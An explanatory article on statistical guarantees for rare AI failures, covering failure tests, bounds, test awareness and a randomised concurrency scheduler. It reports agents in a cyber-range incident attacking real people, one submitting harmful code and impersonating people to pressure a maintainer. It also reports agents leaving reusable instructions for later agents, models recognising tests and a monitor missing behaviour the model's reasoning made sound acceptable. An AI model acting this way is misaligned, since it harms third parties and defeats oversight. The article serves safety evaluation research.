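# Searching for rare failures in AI systems with probabilistic guarantees

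## What would a probabilistic guarantee about a rare AI failure say?

Developers test AI systems before release by running them many times and looking for harmful behaviour, but some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions once in a million conversations, and a coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line) might delete a customer's database once in ten million tasks. A probabilistic guarantee is a mathematical statement that quantifies what a limited search may have missed. Software engineers have had one since 2010 for concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program happen to run in a particular order. Before asking whether a similar guarantee is possible for language models, we have to define what counts as a failure and identify which parts of the process are random.

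### Runs, failure tests and failure probabilities

A run is one complete execution of the system under test, which may be a model response, a conversation, an agent's attempt at a task or a program execution. A failure test is the rule, person or judge model (a second language model that grades outputs) that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The per-run failure probability, written p, is the chance that a run fails when its input is drawn from a stated test distribution, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. In symbols, if X is an input drawn from the distribution D, A is the system's output on X, and F(A) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then p = Pr[F(A) = 1].

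A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get models to explain how to make chlorine gas. A run is one response, and one of their failure tests checks whether a particular chemical keyword appears anywhere in it. This test is easy to apply but rather crude, since a safety warning can contain the same word.

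For a harmful agentic action, the run is longer because it covers the agent's whole session, including tool calls. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as an agent leaking API keys (the passwords programs use to reach online services), deleting an important database or installing a malicious package. The log has to contain enough detail for the failure test to detect such actions, since no judge will catch a deletion that the log leaves out.

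Errors in the failure test matter more as failures get rarer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used two judge models to label the same responses to harmful prompts under the same rubric, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. Suppose the failure probability p is one in a million and a far better judge wrongly flags only one harmless run in ten thousand. That judge would still raise about a hundred false alarms for every real failure.

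The guarantee also depends on the input distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs that are very rare under one distribution can be common under another, especially when an attacker picks them. A failure probability of one in a million on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't limit how often a determined jailbreaker could cause the failure.

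### Why one in a million is not small

If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. A billion runs after release will contain 1,000 failures on average, because 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000. (That average holds even if the failures come in clusters. Runs have to be independent only for statements about the chance of seeing none.)

The gap between those two numbers of runs is realistic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries every day. Larger tests can still miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method used at OpenAI in which an unreleased model writes the next response in real past conversations. They acknowledge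 that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears is a little under 10%.

A failure rate that sounds low can allow many failures over a large number of runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends probabilistic safety requirements for agents because the same prompt can lead to different sequences of actions. As an example, it suggests that the probability of accessing data without prior authentication should be below 0.01. An agent that only just meets this requirement could commit nearly 10,000 violations in a million runs.

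### Two sources of chance

A run can fail because the input is unusual, or because the model happens to sample a bad response to an ordinary input. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a weighted list of options. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the option with the highest weight.

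The elicitation probability, e(x), is the chance that a response sampled from the model for a given prompt x shows the target behaviour. The per-run failure probability, p, is the average of e(x) over the prompts in the test distribution, so p can be low even when e(x) is high for some prompts.

Two models can have the same overall failure probability p, say one in a million, but fail in different ways. In the first, every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. This model will fail about 1,000 times in a billion runs, but a tester who looks only for prompts that reliably break it will find none and judge it safe. The second model fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A tester could sample many responses to a typical prompt without seeing a failure, but a user who finds a bad prompt can repeat it or post it online, and it will produce the harmful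 output every time.

Jones and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. They note that the aggregate risk can be high while the other two are low, as can happen when a model has a small chance of failing on every prompt.

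Researchers often study only one of the two sources of randomness. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, so only the input varies in their experiments. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt and study only the sampling of the response. They criticise Wu and Hilton, and Jones and colleagues, for covering the choice of prompt but not the model's own randomness. The criticism is fair to Wu and Hilton but less fair to Jones and colleagues, whose elicitation probability measures that randomness.

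Larsen tested how much sampling matters in practice by putting 876 harmful prompts to four models, running each prompt with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one verdict from the judge (refuse, partly comply or comply). Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and noise in the judge. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and in the one Larsen examined most closely, the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for the largest current systems. But they do show that one response per prompt is a poor measurement of e(x).

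### Four statements that are easy to confuse

After a test, a developer might report any of the following. In the table, n is the number of runs, q is a probability fixed before the search, and α is an accepted error rate such as 5%.

| Claim | Formal version | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| "We found a failure" | F(Aᵢ) = 1 for some run i among the n | The failure test judged that run correctly |
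| Detection guarantee | If a failure of class C exists, Pr[the search finds one] ≥ q | The failure belongs to C, the search makes its random choices as the proof requires, and the failure test recognises the failure |
| Upper confidence bound | Pr[p ≤ U] ≥ 1 − α, where U is computed from the results | Runs are independent draws from the distribution that p refers to, the failure test is accurate, and the tester followed the stopping rule |
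| Forecast | Risk over n runs ≈ g(results of m runs), with m far below n | The pattern in the m runs continues out to n |

A detection guarantee is a proven lower bound on the chance that a search finds a failure of a stated class, if one exists. Williams and colleagues calculated one for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 sampled responses from a released model. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. With an overall error rate of 5%, the guarantee covers every kind that occurs in at least 0.00286% of responses, or one in 35,000. A kind at that threshold would appear about 20 times on average, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. A kind ten times rarer would appear about twice, too few for the guarantee to cover. The arithmetic is sound, but the guarantee depends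 heavily on the assumption about what the audit would notice. The direct evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

An upper confidence bound is a value computed from test results that lies above the true failure probability with a stated confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a 95% bound of roughly 3/n after n runs without a failure. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many testers followed it, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true probability. It no longer applies if a tester keeps checking the bound and stops as soon as it looks good. Li and colleagues built a bound that remains valid under this kind of checking, but it covers only the chance that the next run fails in a way not seen so far. An agent that often fails in a familiar way can therefore have a very low bound.

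The two kinds of guarantee are connected when the class of failures is defined by frequency. If a search of n random runs has a 95% chance of catching any failure for which p is at least θ, and it catches nothing, then θ is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. If the class is instead defined by how a failure is triggered, a search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound on p.

Neither guarantee means that the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a search has a 95% chance of finding a certain class of failure if one exists, and it finds none. If the tester initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a failure existed, that chance drops to just under 5%. If the tester was initially 90% sure, it is still 31%.

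A forecast has no proven error rate, so its reliability can only be judged from how accurate past forecasts were. Jones and colleagues predicted the risk at 90,000 prompts from measurements on 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For one behaviour, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but 35.2 occurred, about 21 times as many. A forecast can help a developer decide where to look, but the developer should not present it as a bound.

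### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers machines such as autonomous cars and aircraft, separates search from measurement. Falsification is finding one disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. Failure probability estimation is computing how often violations occur, given a model of how likely each disturbance is.

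Someone who only wants to find a failure can choose inputs however they like. If a tester writes 200 adversarial prompts and one causes a failure, that failure is real. But one in 200 is the success rate of that tester's prompts, and ordinary users do not write such prompts. Measuring p requires sampling runs from the stated distribution, or correcting for having sampled them from another one. It also requires more failures, because an estimate based on a single failure has a standard error about as large as the estimate itself. Reducing that error to 10% of the estimate takes around 100 failures.

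When the failure probability p is far below 1/n, n random runs will almost always contain no failures. Wu and Hilton observe that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They also tested a way to estimate p without finding any failure, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would fail. In their experiments this did better than plain sampling, but methods that search for failing inputs and correct the estimate for the bias this introduces generally did better still.

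The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists this task, low-probability estimation, as an open problem in its research agenda. The institute's *Probabilistic Methods* adopts Wu and Hilton's question of how to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property when that probability is too small for random sampling. The institute is concerned about deliberate failures as well as chance failures at scale. An AI system that intends to subvert human supervision may act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and small benchmarks will not contain those cases. The institute asks for new methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmarks, and for ways to find out whether a model contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously.

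Current methods are still far from estimating the probability of a failure as complicated as an agent deleting a database after an hour of tool calls. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies transformers (the standard design for language models) with one to four layers. The "failure" is that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, and its probability ranges from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹.

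### What a structural parameter adds

So far, we have treated the system as a black box described only by p. Sometimes a tester also knows a structural parameter, which is a number that describes how a failure is triggered and limits how large a search must be.

Suppose a program has 20 on/off settings, which allow 1,048,576 configurations. It crashes whenever two particular settings have particular values, whatever the other 18 are, and the tester does not know which two. A random configuration has a one in four chance of triggering the crash, and 20 random configurations will trigger it at least once with a probability of 99.7%. These probabilities would be the same if the program had 1,000 settings, because they depend only on how many settings must have particular values for the crash to happen. If that number is k, the chance per random run is 1/2ᵏ. If the crash required particular values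 for all 20 settings, 20 random runs would find it about 0.002% of the time.

The guarantee for concurrency bugs depends on the bug's depth, which is the number of ordering constraints between steps that are enough to trigger it. The tester doesn't need to know where the bug is but must assume that its depth is small, and the guarantee does not cover bugs that are deeper than assumed.

A language model with a vocabulary of |V| tokens has |V|ᴸ possible responses of L tokens, by Nazeri and colleagues' count. Wu and Hilton's small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so they have about 10⁴⁶⁸ possible responses of 100 tokens. Searching a space this large for a failure is hopeless if the failure depends on most of the tokens at once, or if nobody can say how many it depends on. Size alone does not make a search hopeless, as the program with 1,000 settings shows.

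## How many runs does plain repeated testing need?

Without a structural parameter, a tester can still run the system many times on inputs from the test distribution and count the failures. This method requires no theory of how failures arise, and its mathematics is exact. However, the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the probability of failure.

### The run-count formula

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so N runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. That is the chance of missing the failure. To keep it at or below some value δ, the tester needs

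N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so N is roughly ln(1/δ)/p. This comes to 3.0/p for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure and 4.6/p for a 99% chance.

| Per-run failure probability p | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
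| 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 million | 4.61 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30.0 million | 46.1 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, while each further row of the table takes ten times as many. Generating a few million short chatbot replies is expensive but feasible. If an agent's task takes an hour, however, three million runs take about 340 years of running time, divided among as many machines as the developer can afford.

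By the same formula, a handful of samples can reliably reveal only common behaviours. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, drew up to five responses per prompt from small models and concluded that about three capture most of the observable vulnerability. But three responses have a 95% chance of showing a behaviour only if it appears in at least 63% of responses to that prompt. They would show a one-in-a-thousand behaviour about 0.3% of the time, so the levelling-off Luo and Gowda observed is not evidence about failures that rare.

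### Bounds after clean runs and after failures

The same formula gives an upper confidence bound when N runs produce no failures. If p were large, a clean result would be unlikely. The 95% bound U is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − U)ᴺ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, U is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the exact bound is 0.299% and the rule of three gives 0.3%. The rule is cautious because it always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula. For 99% confidence, the approximation is 4.6/N.

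If k of the N runs fail, the upper bound is the value of U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the equation above. Other values of k require a numerical solution, which, when failures are rare, is about 4.74/N after one failure, 6.30/N after two and 16.96/N after ten.

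The Clopper–Pearson interval gives both a lower and an upper bound, allowing a 2.5% error at each end. The upper bound solves the same equation with 0.025 on the right, and the lower bound is the p at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The interval is valid for any number of runs, unlike the more familiar "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", which shrinks to zero width when there are no failures.

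### Stopping when the results look good

These bounds assume that the tester fixed N in advance. Suppose a developer wants to claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time and plans 299 runs, all of which must pass. When one run fails, the developer extends the test to 473 runs, because the exact bound for one failure in 473 is also below 1%. The developer extends it again to 628 runs after a second failure, and to 773 after a third.

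Suppose the agent actually fails 1% of the time. Any one of the four checks, used alone, would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. Using all four gives the agent four chances, and the probability that it passes at least one is 10.7%. If the developer kept extending the test forever, the agent would be certain to pass eventually.

Sequential tests, also called anytime-valid tests, repair this by limiting the total error over every check the tester might make. One version keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and measures the evidence against the hypothesis that p is at least θ. Before starting, the tester picks a value q smaller than θ. Each clean run multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − θ), which is slightly above 1, and each failure multiplies it by q/θ, which is below 1. If p is exactly θ, the average multiplier is

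(1 − θ) × (1 − q)/(1 − θ) + θ × q/θ = (1 − q) + q = 1.

If p is larger than θ, the average is below 1. The score therefore does not tend to grow when p is at least θ. By Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test goes on. The tester can check the score after every run, stop when it reaches 20, and claim with 95% confidence that p is below θ.

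With θ = 1% and q = 0.1%, a clean run multiplies the score by about 1.009 and a failure divides it by ten. The agent passes after 332 clean runs, compared with 299 for the fixed plan. With one failure, it needs 587 runs instead of 473. This modest increase lets the developer stop at any time. Setting q = 0 gives the original plan of 299 runs, in which a single failure permanently reduces the score to zero. The developer could therefore safely monitor the original plan too, provided they accepted the first failure as final.

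### A real case with 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* on a test in which its researchers gave AI agents a hacking challenge inside a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. They ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attacked a piece of open-source software by submitting a harmful change to the code and posing as several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

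Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6% and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.5%. With no failures, the one-sided bound would have been 1 − 0.05^(1/122), or about 2.4%, so even a clean test of this size would have been compatible with unsanctioned action in one run out of 41.

These figures come from an unusual set-up. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody told the agents not to use the open internet against other people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI says these conditions do not reflect how developers release the models to the public, so the interval does not apply to ordinary use.

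The overall failure rate of 8.2% also combines seven models with different observed rates, so it depends on how AISI divided its 122 runs among them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and, by subtraction, nine of the ten failures, a rate of 21% with an interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one failure in 35 runs. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs, which gives an upper bound of 6.6% for that group.

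The runs also may not have been independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub (a website where programmers share code) with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A failure in one run could therefore make failures in later runs more likely. Ten failures linked in this way provide less information than ten independent ones, so the interval understates the uncertainty. AISI also halted all related evaluations once it discovered the behaviour, so the results may have affected the number of runs.

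### Repeated scenarios

Runs can depend on one another even when the agents never interact. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a follow-up to the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried in none of its 500.

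For 500 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. But these were 100 scenarios with five runs each. If the five runs in a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3.0%. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 500 runs count as about 167 independent runs and the bound is 1.8%. A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to assume a value or use an estimate from a model that did fail.

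Drawing a new scenario for every run avoids the problem, because the runs are then independent even if some scenarios are far more likely than others to cause a failure.

### A test that differs from use

A bound on p holds for the test distribution. To carry it over to real use, the tester has to know how much the two distributions differ. Let R be the largest ratio, over all inputs x, between the probability of x in use and its probability in the test. With e(x) as the chance of failure on input x,

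p_use = Σ D_use(x) e(x) ≤ R × Σ D_test(x) e(x) = R × p_test.

After N clean runs, the bound for real use is therefore 3R/N. If some kind of input is a hundred times more common in use than in the test, this bound is a hundred times weaker. If an input can occur in use but never occurs in the test, R is infinite and there is no bound. Testers rarely know R.

GPT-5.5's clean record shows why this matters. When it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as having no way to carry the attack out. Its reasoning much less often included objections that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models of this kind could take unsanctioned actions more often where doing so is easier. The 0.6% figure therefore applies only to scenarios with similar obstacles.

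Replaying real conversations makes a test more like real use, but the match is incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so their estimates apply best to the remaining conversations. Usage also changes over time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the researchers warn that changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate this comparison. They concluded that sampling only the most recent conversations may be better, since this matches current use more closely, though with some loss of variety.

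### A system that changes after the test

A bound also applies only to the version the tester ran. On the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. For OpenAI's models the rate rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was more than ten times the bound of 0.6% for GPT-5.5.

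The software around a model counts as part of the version being tested. To find out why their forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own past conversations and compared the new responses with those it had given in real use. The rates of misbehaviour differed even though the model and conversations were the same, and this difference explained most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one. If the test environment had behaved exactly like the real one, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to sample responses, which they have since fixed.

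### Models that recognise a test

Statistical bounds assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose that in a share r of test runs the model recognises the test and avoids a failure it would otherwise have produced. The failure probability in the test is then

p_test = (1 − r) × p_use,

and after N clean runs the bound on p_use is 3/((1 − r)N). Three million clean runs give a bound of one in a million if r is 0, but only one in ten thousand if r is 0.99. If the model recognises every test, the runs give no bound. More testing does not help, because clean runs look the same whatever r is.

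Traditional evaluations are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions drove most of its judgements. When the researchers tested models by replaying real conversations, the share GPT-5.2 labelled as evaluations was much closer to 5.38%. This experiment measures whether a model can spot a test when asked. The value of r also depends on whether the model notices without being asked and then changes its behaviour, so it could be much lower than 98.9%.

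One way to estimate r is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. In every model, a simple measurement of that activity separated test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that the model thought it was in a test. Across individual prompts, the internal signal was almost unrelated to the written remarks. Some of the signal may reflect only that benchmark questions look different from ordinary chats. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a lack of remarks doesn't rule out recognition than that these models recognised the tests.

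The problem affects the most reassuring result in the follow-up to AISI's incident. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs, which would give a bound of 1.0% if the runs were independent. But Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment (whether they would act as their developers intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

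Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily because it thought no real people were involved. Its 32% rate could therefore overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. However, a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard, because it can be wrong. In AISI's original incident, Mythos 5 stated that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

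### Errors in the failure test

All these calculations also assume that the failure test is correct. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far two failure tests can differ. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small models with 50 harmful requests each. One method translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the response back into English.

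Keyword matching counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. By that measure, this method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), but a judge model following a written rubric counted only 4 successes out of 150 (2.7%). The keyword figure is clearly too high, because 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers read from one model merely translated the request back into English. The judge's figure may also be wrong, since nobody had independently checked its accuracy in this setting.

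Let s be the share of real failures that a judge flags and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The overall share of flagged runs is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ and the judge catches every failure but has a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, three million runs would produce about three real failures and 3,000 false alarms. A flagged run would then have about a 0.1% chance of being a real failure. If the tester counts every flag as a failure, the estimated failure rate will settle near 10⁻³, and more runs won't correct it.

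Subtracting the expected false alarms hardly helps. Even a tester who knew f exactly would need about nine billion runs before the real failures stood out from random variation in the number of false alarms by three standard deviations. Having people read the flagged transcripts is far more practical. At five minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take 250 hours. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, though, the three billion runs needed would produce about three million false alarms. A second judge could filter the flagged transcripts first, but two language models reading the same transcript may well make the same mistakes.

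False alarms also build up when a tester gives the model several attempts at each request and counts any success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks after 50 attempts each, if its mistakes were independent. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither keyword matching nor the judge model recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the judge model counted half, and an informal manual review counted about 42%. The extra responses exposed failures that a single response missed, but they also gave keyword matching more chances to be wrong.

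If the judge catches only a share s of failures, a tester needs about 3/(s × p) runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs at rate p. After N runs with no detected failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(sN). A judge that misses half of all failures doubles both numbers compared with a judge that catches every failure. Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't correct for this, because the missed failures are in the unflagged ones.

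To measure s, the tester needs known failures. If the judge catches 59 out of 59, then s is at least 95% with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But when real failures are too rare to collect, the tester has to construct examples, and a judge that catches those may still miss real failures. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. For failures that the model justifies convincingly, s could be close to zero even if the judge catches every constructed example.

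## How does a randomised scheduler guarantee a chance of finding a concurrency bug?

With plain repeated testing, the tester has to accept whatever failure probability the system happens to have. Runs of a concurrent program differ because its parts take turns in a different order each time, and a tester who controls that order can raise the chance of exposing a bug. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) shows how to choose the order at random so that every bug of a certain kind has at least a known chance of appearing in each run. The method is called Probabilistic Concurrency Testing (PCT), and researchers still compare new tools with it, as *REINS* (2026) does.

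### A lost update

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others. *Concurrency*, a set of lecture slides by Won, describes a multi-threaded program as one with more than one point of execution, all sharing the same memory. A schedule is the order in which the threads take their steps, and a scheduler is the software that decides which thread goes next.

Vassar College's *Concurrency Intro* (2026) gives an example in which two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 50. A processor typically takes three steps to do what looks like a single action. It loads the counter from memory into a register (a small store that belongs to the thread), adds 1 there, and writes the result back. If Thread 1 finishes before Thread 2 starts, the counter ends at 52. If both threads load 50 before either writes, both write 51 and one update is lost.

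These six steps have 20 possible schedules, and 18 of them lose an update. The other two, in which one thread finishes before the other starts, give the correct result of 52. An ordinary test may still show 52 nearly every time, because operating systems usually let a thread run for many steps before switching to another.

Burckhardt and colleagues define a concurrency bug as one that appears in some of a program's schedules but not in all of them.

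### Why the problem looks hopeless

If a program has n threads and takes k steps in total, the scheduler picks one of n threads at each step, so there are about nᵏ schedules. This is an overcount because it includes sequences that give a thread more steps than it has. For the counter, it gives 64 instead of 20. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012) gives the exact number for n threads with m steps each, (nm)!/(m!)ⁿ. Two threads of 100 instructions each have about 10⁵⁹ schedules. Trying them all at a billion schedules a second would take about 3 × 10⁴² years.

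Choosing schedules at random guarantees little if any schedule could be the only one that fails. Suppose a program with n threads and k steps has nᵏ possible schedules, and an adversary who knows how the scheduler works chooses which one fails. The schedules' probabilities add up to 1, so at least one has a probability of 1/nᵏ or less, and the adversary can choose that one. No randomised scheduler can therefore guarantee a better than 1/nᵏ chance of finding the bug, whichever schedule triggers it. For one program that Burckhardt and colleagues tested, with 5 threads and 9,631 steps, this is about one in 10⁶⁷³².

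PCT avoids this limit by giving up on bugs that depend on the position of every step. These are most of the conceivable bugs, but programmers don't write them. A typical concurrency bug appears whenever a few key steps happen in the wrong order, whatever the rest of the program does, and a huge number of schedules put those steps in that order.

### Bug depth

The depth of a concurrency bug is the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. An ordering constraint requires a particular step in one thread to come before a particular step in another. Burckhardt and colleagues illustrate the idea with short examples like these:

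| Bug | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Constraints that trigger it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering bug | Creates object t | Reads t | Read t before creating it | 1 |
| Atomicity violation | Sets x to null | Checks that x is not null, then uses x | Check x before setting it to null; set it to null before using it | 2 |
| Deadlock | Locks a, then b | Locks b, then a | Thread 1 locks a before Thread 2 does; Thread 2 locks b before Thread 1 does | 2 |
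| Ordering bug behind a flag | Sets a flag to true, then creates t | Reads t if the flag is true | Set the flag before checking it; read t before creating it | 2 |

An atomicity violation happens when the programmer expects two steps of one thread to run without interruption, but another thread interferes between them. For example, Thread 2 checks that x is not null (empty), Thread 1 sets x to null, and Thread 2 crashes when it tries to use x. In a deadlock between two threads, each holds a lock (a token that only one thread can hold at a time) that the other needs, so both wait forever. When more threads wait on each other in a circle, the deadlock's depth equals the number of threads in the circle.

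The flag in the last example raises the depth of the ordering bug from 1 to 2. Reading t before it is created is no longer enough to trigger the bug, because Thread 2 skips the read if it checks the flag too early. Thread 1 must also set the flag before Thread 2 checks it, which is a second constraint.

A bug's depth is different from the number of times a scheduler has to interrupt a thread to trigger it. Suppose Thread 2 waits for a signal from Thread 1 instead of checking a flag, and Thread 1 sends the signal just before creating t. To trigger the bug, the scheduler has to interrupt Thread 1 between the signal and the creation. The depth is still only 1, because Thread 2 waits until the signal arrives and so can't skip the read.

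The lost update has depth 2, since each thread has to load the counter before the other writes to it.

The guarantee is useful only if real bugs are shallow, and there is reasonable evidence that they are. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs in the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice. Enforcing an order between two threads was enough to trigger 96% of them, and enforcing an order among at most four memory accesses was enough for 92%. Ordering four accesses takes three constraints, so most of these bugs probably have a depth of 3 or less, although control flow could increase it.

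Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, found that one or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5% of 200 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system. Both studies could be somewhat optimistic, because they sampled bugs that someone had already found, understood and documented. A bug that needs ten steps in a specific order is less likely to be in such a sample.

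### Why flipping a coin at every step fails

An obvious way to randomise a schedule is to flip a coin at every step to decide which thread runs next. For the counter, both updates survive only if the first three flips all pick the same thread, so this method finds the bug in three runs out of four.

Choosing which thread runs next by coin flip can be very unlikely to find a bug in a longer program, even a bug of depth 1. In an example from Burckhardt and colleagues, Thread 1 checks that b is not 0, carries out m unrelated steps and then sets a to 0. Thread 2 checks that a is not 0, carries out unrelated steps of its own and then sets b to 0. Thread 2's check fails if Thread 1 has already set a to 0, so the bug depends on a single ordering constraint. But Thread 1 takes m + 2 steps to get there, so the first m + 2 coin flips must all pick Thread 1. The probability of that is 1/2ᵐ⁺², which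 is about one in a million with 18 unrelated steps and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ with 98.

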